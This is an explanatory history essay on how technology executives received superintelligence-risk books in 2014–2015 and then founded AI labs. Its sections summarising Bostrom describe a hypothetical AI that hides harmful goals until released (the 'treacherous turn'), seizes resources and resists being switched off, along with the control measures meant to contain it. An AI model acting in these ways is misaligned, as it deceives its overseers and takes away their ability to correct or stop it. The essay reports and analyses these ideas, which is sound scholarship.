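# How technology executives read the superintelligence-risk books and essays of 2014–2015, and what they did next

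## What the books and essays said about timing and power

Between 2013 and early 2015, a handful of books and essays on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence reached readers far outside the small circle that had debated the subject until then. All of them argued that people may one day build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could end human history unless their makers first learn how to control them. Some of the best-known technology executives publicly recommended these works, and by the end of 2015 a few of them had founded an organisation to build such machines. Did works meant as warnings persuade executives that the technology was near and that it was worth trying to build it first?

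Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is well beyond AGI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 of "superhuman machine intelligence", meaning roughly the same thing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

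The works appeared in this order, with two company dates among them:

- 2013: James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a journalistic book with the subtitle "Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era".
- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI.
- May 2014: the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in the newspaper *The Independent* that the creation of AI could be the biggest event in human history, and also the last.
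- July 2014: Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, set out the argument at book length. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page gives 3 July as the publication date.
- January 2015: Tim Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, began a two-part essay for general readers on his blog Wait But Why. The second part followed within two weeks.
- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory.

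Google made its deal with DeepMind before three of the four works came out, so those three cannot have prompted it. Some readers also knew the ideas in Bostrom's book before they read it. In the acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks several dozen people for extensive discussions that helped clarify his thinking, including Musk, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. These readers may have influenced Bostrom as well as been influenced by him.

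The central idea was also much older than any of the four works. Barrat's title recalls a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Bostrom quotes. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's book, the most detailed of the four, is largely an attempt to find out how much depends on that condition.

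### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom begins with the routes by which superintelligence could come about. Programmers might write an AI. Neuroscientists might scan a human brain and run the copy as software, which he calls whole brain emulation. People might also raise their own intelligence (for instance by selecting embryos), connect brains to computers, or organise themselves better. Having several routes raises the chance that at least one leads to superintelligence. Miles Brundage's review in *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), notes that Bostrom treats AI as the most plausible route.

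Bostrom argues that machines could outperform brains partly because of their physical advantages. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. Programmers can also edit software and make as many copies as their hardware can run, and the copies can pool what they learn. Bostrom is warier of a popular argument that engineers will soon match evolution because evolution has already produced intelligence. He replies that this puts an upper bound on the difficulty, but that the bound could lie far above anything engineers can yet do.

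Bostrom calls an AI's passage from the level of an ordinary adult to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to negotiate treaties and test safeguards. A moderate one takes months or years. A fast takeoff, which some writers call "hard", lasts minutes, hours or days, so humanity's fate depends on preparations made beforehand. Bostrom separates the speed of the takeoff from its date, since a person can believe that machines will take a very long time to reach the human level but will then quickly surpass it.

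To think about the speed he proposes a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, and it is higher when the same amount of effort produces less improvement. Recalcitrance can change as the work proceeds. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the work speeds up again near the end because few places are left to try.

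Bostrom sees several reasons why recalcitrance might be low just as a machine reaches the human level. A single missing insight may have held back the whole design, so that the machine jumps from well below people to well above them when somebody finds that insight. Or the machine may lack only knowledge. He imagines a system that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as a program that processes 500 million web pages. It could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project whose AI runs on one personal computer could also multiply its computing power by thousands for a million dollars. He calls such unused reserves an overhang.

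Optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system, can also grow. Bostrom expresses the growth rate of the system's intelligence as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. O combines the efforts of the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. The system contributes almost nothing at first. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than everyone else together, and from then on every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If R is constant and the system does all the work, intelligence grows exponentially.

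If R falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. Bostrom takes R = 1/I and supposes that a constant outside effort, c, has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals c, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold shortly before 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value, although physical limits would stop a real machine sooner.

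He offers this curve only as an illustration. He writes that the relation is merely qualitative until someone says how to measure intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance, and he concedes that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve near the human level. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one.

Critics challenged both halves of the fraction. Brundage cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when more money goes into them, which weakens the link between effort and progress. He also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, who thought that recalcitrance might rise steeply. Bengio said that growing complexity could block progress in AI research, and that it might also explain why whales and elephants are not super-intelligent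 despite having bigger brains than ours. He called all such views, including his own, informed guesses. No data available in 2014 could have settled the matter, and readers who came away sure of a fast takeoff were more certain than Bostrom was.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Takeoff speed matters because it determines how large an advantage the first project gains. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. A project that used such a lead to suppress its competitors would create a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a set of self-enforcing global norms.

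Bostrom works through a case in which one project reaches the human level six months before its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts one year. The AI takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined abilities of humanity. The table also shows a shorter and a longer takeoff with the same lead.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival stands when the leader finishes |
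|---|---|
| Six weeks | Four and a half months short of starting its own takeoff |
| One year | Six months into its takeoff, three months short of the crossover |
| Thirty years | Twenty-nine and a half years into its takeoff |

In the six-week case, the leader has a superintelligence for months while nobody else has a machine at the human level, so its advantage is decisive. In the one-year case, both projects are in takeoff at once, but Bostrom argues that the leader still wins because the rival has not reached the stretch where growth explodes. In the thirty-year case, the rival is almost level at the end, and the lead is probably not decisive, though this depends largely on the shape of the growth curve. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, who move further apart when the one in front passes the top and begins to roll down. A long takeoff with a very steep finish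 could therefore still reward a small lead.

A six-month lead is realistic. Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gaps between them ranged from about one month for the first human in space to about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was about 49 months. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So a reader who accepted his view of takeoff speed had reason to think an ordinary head start could decide who controls the future, whether the contest came in ten years or in eighty.

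The economist Robin Hanson rejected this part of the argument. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many separate mental modules. On this view, there is no single place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, a company that builds AGI first gains a valuable product and some months of profit. Brundage thought the book hardly settled the issue, which depends on how innovation and society will develop.

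### Why the winner might lose control

Bostrom argues that the project that wins the race to superintelligence may not end up in charge. One of the two theses behind this argument, the orthogonality thesis, holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Intelligence here means how well an agent achieves its goals, not whether those goals are wise or kind. Bostrom adds that it is technically much easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

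According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to have the same intermediate ones. An agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Even the pi-calculating machine could use more computers, and so more matter and energy. People are made of atoms it could use, depend on resources it could take, and might try to switch it off. Bostrom combines this thesis with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and sees "the outlines of an argument" that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

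Testing the machine first does not help much. A sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would behave well while people could still stop it, since good behaviour is the surest way to be let out. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour the treacherous turn. It is one reason he thinks the control problem, making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend, looks hard and may allow only one attempt.

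Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by sealing it off from the world, stunting its abilities or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. Its makers might write rules for it, give it modest ambitions, or have it work out what people would want on reflection. Instructions in plain words are risky. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI ordered to keep people safe and happy entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Brundage judged that none of the better solutions in the book was developed enough for anyone to build soon.

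Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review article also titled *Superintelligence*, accepted much of Bostrom's reasoning about takeoff but disputed the inference that it would lead to catastrophe. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, complained that formal arguments that a terrible outcome was possible became, in informal discussion, claims that it was likely. He also thought Bostrom had mistaken the dangers of one design, a machine that maximises a reward, for dangers of AI in general. Bostrom's book gives the first complaint some support. He admits "loose ends" where he first sets out the case for doom, yet his closing pages compare humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Goertzel added that nearly all the core ideas had appeared earlier in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI risk. The book's novelty lay in its care and its academic standing, which could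 make those ideas acceptable to new readers.

### What Bostrom said about dates

Bostrom thinks superintelligence is "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. He writes in the preface that he is not arguing that a big breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date precisely, and on the last page he says the intelligence explosion might still be many decades away.

His numbers come from surveys of four groups, who gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence". The surveys defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The medians were:

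| Respondents | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups together | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined estimate of the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving is 2040. This matches the estimate from the AGI conferences, while the other three groups put it eight to ten years later. People who attend AGI conferences are presumably more inclined than most to think AGI achievable, so the combined estimate is probably biased toward an early date. Bostrom warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and that the opinions are unreliable. The respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.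 He draws only what he calls a weak conclusion, that human-level AI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of coming much sooner or much later.

He thought the experts gave too little weight to late dates, and that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. He also noted that forecasters since the 1940s had kept placing intelligent machines about twenty years ahead. He calls that distance a sweet spot because it is near enough to attract attention, but far enough off that the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check.

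The people surveyed gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a fast transition was more likely than they did. In his view, human-level AI could be distant, but the takeoff to superintelligence would probably be quick. A reader who remembered only the quick takeoff would have found the book far more urgent than his dates for human-level AI suggested.

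One of Bostrom's nearer forecasts soon proved too slow. He wrote that programs for the board game Go might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Results like this gave executives who followed the field a reason to shorten their timelines that did not depend on philosophical arguments.

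Many AI researchers thought the subject was premature. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) reported that prominent researchers found his basic views implausible, at a time when AI could barely get a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he worried about it no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Brundage answered that such critics missed the point, because Bostrom's case for starting research early rests on the difficulty of control and holds even if the machines are decades away. Goertzel read the book the same way, arguing that by its logic even a 1% chance that AGI was near would justify close attention.

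Goertzel, one of the book's critics, expected human-level AI in one to two decades, well before the survey medians. The belief that AGI was near could therefore also come from people who were not warning about it.

Still, the imagery suggested more urgency than the cautious statements did. Bostrom writes that people who hold the bomb to their ear can hear "a faint ticking sound", just before he allows for many decades of delay. Khatchadourian quoted the ticking line in the second paragraph of his profile.

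### What he advised about races

Bostrom's book says that the first project to reach superintelligence may gain control of everything. This could easily be read as advice to get there first, and other passages lend that reading some support. He thinks a small team, or even a lone programmer, might make the last breakthrough in AI, especially if most of the earlier work is public. Intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising projects, although he expected governments to nationalise any they thought were close to a takeoff. He also writes that private individuals have the best chance of reducing the risk as long as states and other big players remain mostly unaware of it, which a wealthy founder could read as a description of his own position.

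Bostrom spends part of a chapter on the dangers of races, in which projects that fear being overtaken have reason to skimp on safety. He also warns that solving some technical problems in AI could do net harm, because the solutions would bring machine intelligence closer without doing as much for control. He recommends strategic analysis, safety research, and a network of donors who understand existential risk, but starting a well-meaning rival laboratory is not among his recommendations.

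In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom favours early collaboration between projects. While nobody knows which project will lead, each has a selfish reason to agree to share the benefits, and that reason weakens as the front-runner becomes clear. He acknowledges that a joint international project would need extreme secrecy and a great deal of trust between states, and that collaboration may make things more dangerous if it speeds up progress. For the time being he proposes a looser moral norm, which he calls the common good principle. It holds that superintelligence should be built only to benefit humanity as a whole, and that its makers should be guided by ethical ideals that most people share.

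A firm could honour the principle and still make a profit by adopting a "windfall clause", under which shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole receives the rest. Bostrom thought such a promise would cost a firm almost nothing, since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling. This made the principle easy to adopt, but it also meant that adopting it revealed little about anyone's motives. Brundage found this part of the book thin. He wrote that it identifies collaboration as critical without suggesting how to bring it about among companies that compete in a market.

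By 2026 Bostrom had moved some way from this caution. A paper of his mostly favours an early launch of superintelligence if one counts only the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks this position as reckless.

### The version most people read

Far more people probably met these ideas through a blog than through a dense university-press book. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, guessed that Urban's two posts were already among the most-read introductions to the topic since a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil almost a decade earlier. Melody Guan (2015) recommended them as a perfect primer for the layperson in *Wait But Why*, published that June on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

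Urban's presentation is more urgent than Bostrom's from the first line. Urban introduced AI as "the topic everyone in the world should be talking about" and titled his second part "Our Immortality or Extinction", which leaves only two possible outcomes. Bostrom also expected an extreme outcome, good or bad, to be somewhat likelier than a middling one, but he presented this as a personal leaning that differed from the survey results.

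The accounts of takeoff differ in a similar way. In *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, Jason Kottke (2015) relayed Urban's account of self-improvement on his blog. In that account, an AI at the level of a village idiot aims to improve its own intelligence. It reaches Einstein's level, which makes the next improvement easier, so its leaps grow larger and come faster. Bostrom uses the same two figures, borrowed from Yudkowsky, to argue that the distance between a dull person and a genius looks large to people but may be tiny on the full range of possible minds. He then says that it is difficult to predict the recalcitrance of the first human-level AI, meaning how hard it will be to improve. The version Kottke relays leaves out recalcitrance.

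Muehlhauser, who studied AI risk and broadly agreed with the posts, thought many details needed correction or clarification. His reply appeared in May 2015, about four months after the first post. By then, someone who had read only the posts could have a vivid idea of how fast superintelligence might come while knowing very little about how unsure Bostrom was of this.

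## Public recommendations by technology executives, 2014–2016

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* within nine months of its publication. Musk also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, and Gates recommended Bostrom's book again in 2016. Ian Hogarth, a British technology founder and investor who later chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, recommended *Superintelligence* in notes on his website.

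Some of these statements survive word for word and others only in reports. Musk made his on Twitter, and the journalist Pasick reprinted two of the tweets in full in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported his recommendation of Barrat. Gates spoke at two conferences. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described what he said at one in *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), and a reporter covered the other in Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*. Altman had just taken over Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, when he wrote the line that Ough (2025) quotes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Hogarth gives the fullest statement in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, going through the book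 point by point.

| Person and role | Date | Work | Words used | What the person took from it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | 3 August 2014 | *Superintelligence* | "Worth reading" | AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and calls for great care | Pasick |
| Elon Musk | By 4 August 2014 | *Our Final Invention* | "also worth reading" | Nothing beyond its relevance to "AI risk" | The Christian Science Monitor |
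| Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator | Early 2015 | *Superintelligence* | "the best thing I've seen" | It was the best treatment of AI risk he knew | Ough |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | 29 March 2015 | *Superintelligence* | "highly recommend" | The risk is as serious as Musk thinks | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Bill Gates | 1 June 2016 | *Superintelligence*, with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* | "the holy grail" (of AI itself) | The two books help people understand an exciting field | Quartz |
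| Ian Hogarth, founder and investor | Undated, after July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | "would recommend" | Takeoff may be fast, one project may dominate, and a race would punish caution | Hogarth |

Other executives may have recommended these works. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, often appeared beside Musk and Gates in lists of technologists worried about AI. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an event notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists him this way but mentions no book, so it is not evidence that he recommended one.

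### What a recommendation can show

Reports about these executives often fail to distinguish between reading a book, recommending it and accepting its argument. People recommend books they have only read parts of, and books they think are important but wrong. They can also accept only part of an argument. A reader of *Superintelligence* might agree that the takeoff would be fast but doubt that one project would gain control of the world. Another might agree with both claims and still expect no takeoff before 2080.

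A public recommendation shows that the executive knew of the work by that date and thought it worth other people's time. These recommendations also show a willingness to take up a subject that many AI researchers considered fanciful. Any reason the executive gave may show which part of the work made an impression.

It is much harder to tell whether the work changed the person's mind, because someone who already worries about AI is more likely to read a book about its dangers and recommend it. Detecting a change requires knowing what the person thought beforehand. A recommendation also doesn't show what the person thought about timelines, unless they mention them, or what they later did with their money.

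The recommendations in the table are not independent judgments either. Bostrom's acknowledgments show that Musk had discussed these ideas with him before the book came out, and Gates made his first recommendation while agreeing with Musk in front of an audience.

### Musk's tweets of August 2014

Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence* a month after its British publication. He called it "worth reading", urged people to be "super careful with AI" and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, he commented after reading the book, which was not due out in the United States until 1 September. The tweet does not show how much of it he had read, but the early date suggests that he took some trouble to get a copy or was sent one.

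In another tweet that day, Musk hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system and is not needed once that system is running. In Musk's comparison, humanity's role in history would be to create the machines that replace it.

This was a much stronger claim than "worth reading". Musk said that an outcome he called unfortunate was becoming more likely, though he gave no date or probability. He also did not say what had persuaded him. It could have been Bostrom's arguments, his conversations with AI researchers, or what he had seen as an investor. The Christian Science Monitor noted that he was putting money into Vicarious, an AI company whose backers also included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. In June,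 before the book's publication, he had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on developments, as the newspaper recalled in October in *Will the machines take over?*.

Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* quoted Musk's first tweet and concluded that the book had clearly had "a deep impact", citing the boot loader tweet as proof. Two tweets on the same day are weak evidence that the book caused the opinion. Recommending something on Twitter also takes little effort, and Musk praised the film *Guardians of the Galaxy* there the same weekend.

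Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons could support more than one policy, since governments have both signed treaties to limit such weapons and raced to build them. At the time, Musk used it only to argue for caution. In March 2015, speaking alongside Gates, he said that releasing nuclear energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult, so people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. Less than nine months later, he and Altman announced OpenAI, a laboratory that would build AI as well as study its safety. He had not hinted at such a plan in his statements about the books.

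Musk's recommendation of Barrat's book was even briefer. The CEO Library, a website that collects executives' reading tips and may earn commission on the books, quotes him as saying that "While on the subject of AI risk", the book was "also worth reading". The site is a weak source by itself, but press reports from August 2014 confirm that Musk recommended the book.

The publicity for Barrat's book was more urgent about timing than anything in Bostrom. The description on OverDrive, a service that supplies libraries with e-books, suggests that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence "in as little as a decade", and that companies and government agencies are spending billions on the effort. Bostrom's combined survey put the even-odds date for human-level AI at 2040, more than twice as far away. To judge by Pasick's summary of Barrat, the two books make much the same argument about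 danger. A reader who came away from Barrat expecting AGI soon, with large organisations already competing for it, would have had some basis for this in the publisher's marketing. Musk did not say whether he shared that expectation.

### Gates in China and California

Gates made his first recommendation at the Boao Forum for Asia, a yearly conference of political and business leaders in Hainan, China. According to *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, hosted a breakfast session there on 29 March 2015. He interviewed Gates and Musk, and the conversation turned to the risks of AI.

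At Boao, Gates said that he took the risk as seriously as Musk did and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. As Khatchadourian reported, he also said that he began to disagree when people claimed AI was not a problem, and he asked how they could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". He had already expressed concern in an answer on Reddit that January.

These comments go beyond recommending the book, because Gates also agreed with its main conclusion that the danger is real and difficult to deal with. He may also have accepted Bostrom's view of takeoff. The website Reducing Suffering compares well-known people's opinions on takeoff speed and lists Gates as having little disagreement with Musk or Bostrom. By that account, he thought AGI would become extremely powerful very quickly once people worked out how to build it, though this does not establish when he expected that to happen.

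Reports of Gates's other remarks differ in ways that affect their meaning. China Daily (2015) quoted him in English as saying that Musk had invested "in the development of AI, which is very good". In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that Gates had called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme on beneficial AI "absolutely fantastic". Musk was paying for that programme, so both reports may describe the same remark. If so, China Daily misreported praise for safety research as praise for building AI. Tegmark's version is more credible because the newspaper's English is garbled elsewhere in the passage, although Tegmark stood to benefit from the compliment.

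Li had his own reasons to ask about AI. That month he had proposed a "China Brain" project, in which the Chinese government, and particularly the army, would help make the country a world leader in AI. According to Wan, in *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes*, Gates commented on the project on the day of the Boao session and advised China to learn from what the United States and Japan had got right and wrong. He treated a state-led push in AI as an ordinary question of industrial policy on the same day that he recommended Bostrom's book, which discusses both the dangers of superintelligence and races to develop it.

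Gates recommended the book again on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event in California. He was on stage with Melinda Gates to talk about their philanthropy, and when he turned to AI he also recommended *The Master Algorithm* (2015), an introduction to machine learning for general readers by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos argues that researchers are looking for a single algorithm that could derive all knowledge from data, and that its invention would be one of the greatest advances in the history of science.

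Domingos explains why people should want to build very intelligent machines, whereas Bostrom is concerned with what could go wrong if they succeed. Gates seemed to see no conflict between the two books. He called AI "the most exciting thing going on" and the "holy grail" of computer science, the dream of everybody who had ever worked in the field. Melinda Gates said she could tell what was on his mind from the books in his bag, and that many had been about AI.

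Of the statements in the table, Gates's comes closest to combining a warning about the technology with an attraction to it. It is poor evidence that the warning produced the attraction, because Gates was describing a dream that computer scientists had held for decades, and he had been in the field for some forty years before Bostrom's book came out. He had also been reading widely on AI, so any effect of one book is hard to separate from the effect of the others.

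In a later interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, alongside Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Gates said that he and Musk disagreed about the threat from AI, according to Inverse's *Elon Musk and Bill Gates Have the Nerdiest Beef Over A.I*. His Boao remarks agreeing with Musk are therefore good evidence of his views in March 2015 but much weaker evidence of his views in later years.

### Hogarth's reading notes

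Hogarth co-founded the concert-listing company Songkick before he became an investor. He finished *Superintelligence* on a flight to the United States and posted his notes because he thought a few friends might be interested. The notes are undated, so they must be later than July 2014, when the book came out, but may be later than 2016. They are still useful because they show what an investor picked out of a long and difficult book.

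Hogarth began with Bostrom's combined survey figures for human-level AI and added, with a smiley, that the experts were plausibly at the optimistic end of the spectrum. The caveat is reasonable, but he left out Bostrom's own reservations about the surveys.

Hogarth wrote that Bostrom "convincingly argues" that an intelligence explosion may quickly follow human-level AI. He also reported Bostrom's argument that one project could then accelerate past the rest, but did not say whether he accepted it. That argument reminded him of what Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, had written about the industry's growing concentration of power. Hogarth was particularly interested in the suggestion that firms or nations made up of machines could grow far larger than human ones, because transactions between digital agents would cost less. Lanier dismissed the wider argument,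 telling Khatchadourian that people who claimed to be discussing technology here were really discussing religion.

Hogarth focused mostly on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. He retold Bostrom's example of a machine that must make exactly 1,000 paperclips. It makes them easily but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it takes over the resources of the universe to recount them. He also described a cautious procedure in which a group of machines with safe values builds one that is only slightly more intelligent, so that they can test whether its values are still safe. The process then repeats.

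He concluded that if companies or countries are racing to develop superintelligence, the winner is unlikely to be the one that stops to carry out such tests, a point he called "terrifying". He thought "move fast and break things", once Facebook's motto, was a bad rule for something so powerful. He ended his notes by asking how to share the economic windfall with all of humanity.

Hogarth wrote down both halves of Bostrom's argument about a decisive lead, the rewards for the leader and the danger of the race, but the only practical lesson he drew was about the danger. The same argument could have tempted an investor to find the likely winner and buy a stake in it. Because Hogarth explained his reasons at length, his notes are also better evidence that he had read Bostrom than the short endorsements by Musk and Gates are that they had. For example, he remembered that the number of horses in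 the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, a comparison Bostrom uses when he discusses what might happen to human workers.

### How the ideas reached executives

Executives could also come across these ideas through institutions, talks and social events. Bostrom sat on the board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Jaan Tallinn of Skype had helped to found. Musk was one of the centre's advisers by January 2015, according to its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Bostrom gave a talk at Google in 2014. A photograph from the 2015 "Billionaires' Dinner" held by Edge, a website and salon run by the literary agent John Brockman, shows Bostrom with Salar Kamangar, a Google executive and former head of YouTube.

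The most important meeting was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, for which the programme and a group photograph appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tallinn helped to pay for it, and the three founders of DeepMind sat on its scientific organising committee. People named in the photograph include:

- Elon Musk and JB Straubel, Tesla's chief technology officer
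- Jaan Tallinn
- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, which Google now owned
- Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious
- Kent Walker, Google's general counsel
- Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI

The caption does not name Gates or Altman.

Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The other speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the panel. The organisers kept journalists out, and participants needed permission to repeat what others had said. The institute later posted slides from the other three speakers but none from Musk, so there is little public record of what he argued.

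That morning, Hassabis, George and the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell had given talks on how and when people would create human-level AI, which two of the three were trying to build. Khatchadourian reported that organisers also surveyed participants on when a machine would reason as well as a person. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who had spoken on the same question in the opening session, gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive.

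The mood had changed since the main professional association of AI researchers held a meeting on the subject at Asilomar, California, about six years earlier. Selman, who helped to organise that meeting, recalled the attitude there as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Since then, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to produce results that surprised people in the field. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who would also attend the Puerto Rico conference, predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the contents of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, and Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.

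An executive who attended could therefore have shortened his timeline for reasons that had little to do with Bostrom, after spending three days with people who were building AI and had just watched it improve faster than expected. This makes it hard to credit any particular book with a change of view in 2015, especially Musk's, since he could have learned from the book, the conference and his investments.

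### Who signed the open letter

Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. The letter had more than 5,000 signatories by the time the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, described the results of the conference, and it now has more than 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists several technology executives and investors among the prominent signatories, including Musk, Wozniak, Tallinn, Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund, Jen-Hsun Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious.

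Signing the letter committed the executives to very little. It does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or any of the four works. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone would dispute. It also notes that as AI moves from the laboratory into products, even small improvements become worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment in research.

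The list of signatories is a poor guide to who agreed with Bostrom. Two critics of *Superintelligence*, Oren Etzioni and Ben Goertzel, signed. Etzioni went on to speak of a "Frankenstein complex" that summer, and Goertzel rejected Bostrom's inference that catastrophe was the likely outcome. Gates, as Quartz pointed out, had recommended the book twice by June 2016 without having signed.

People who were building AI also helped to present the letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version published in *AI Magazine* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), lists ten authors, five of whom were founders of DeepMind or Vicarious. They evidently saw no contradiction between supporting safety research and trying to build more capable machines. They had started their companies before Bostrom's book came out, so neither the book nor the letter can explain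 why they began.

### Press coverage and book publicity

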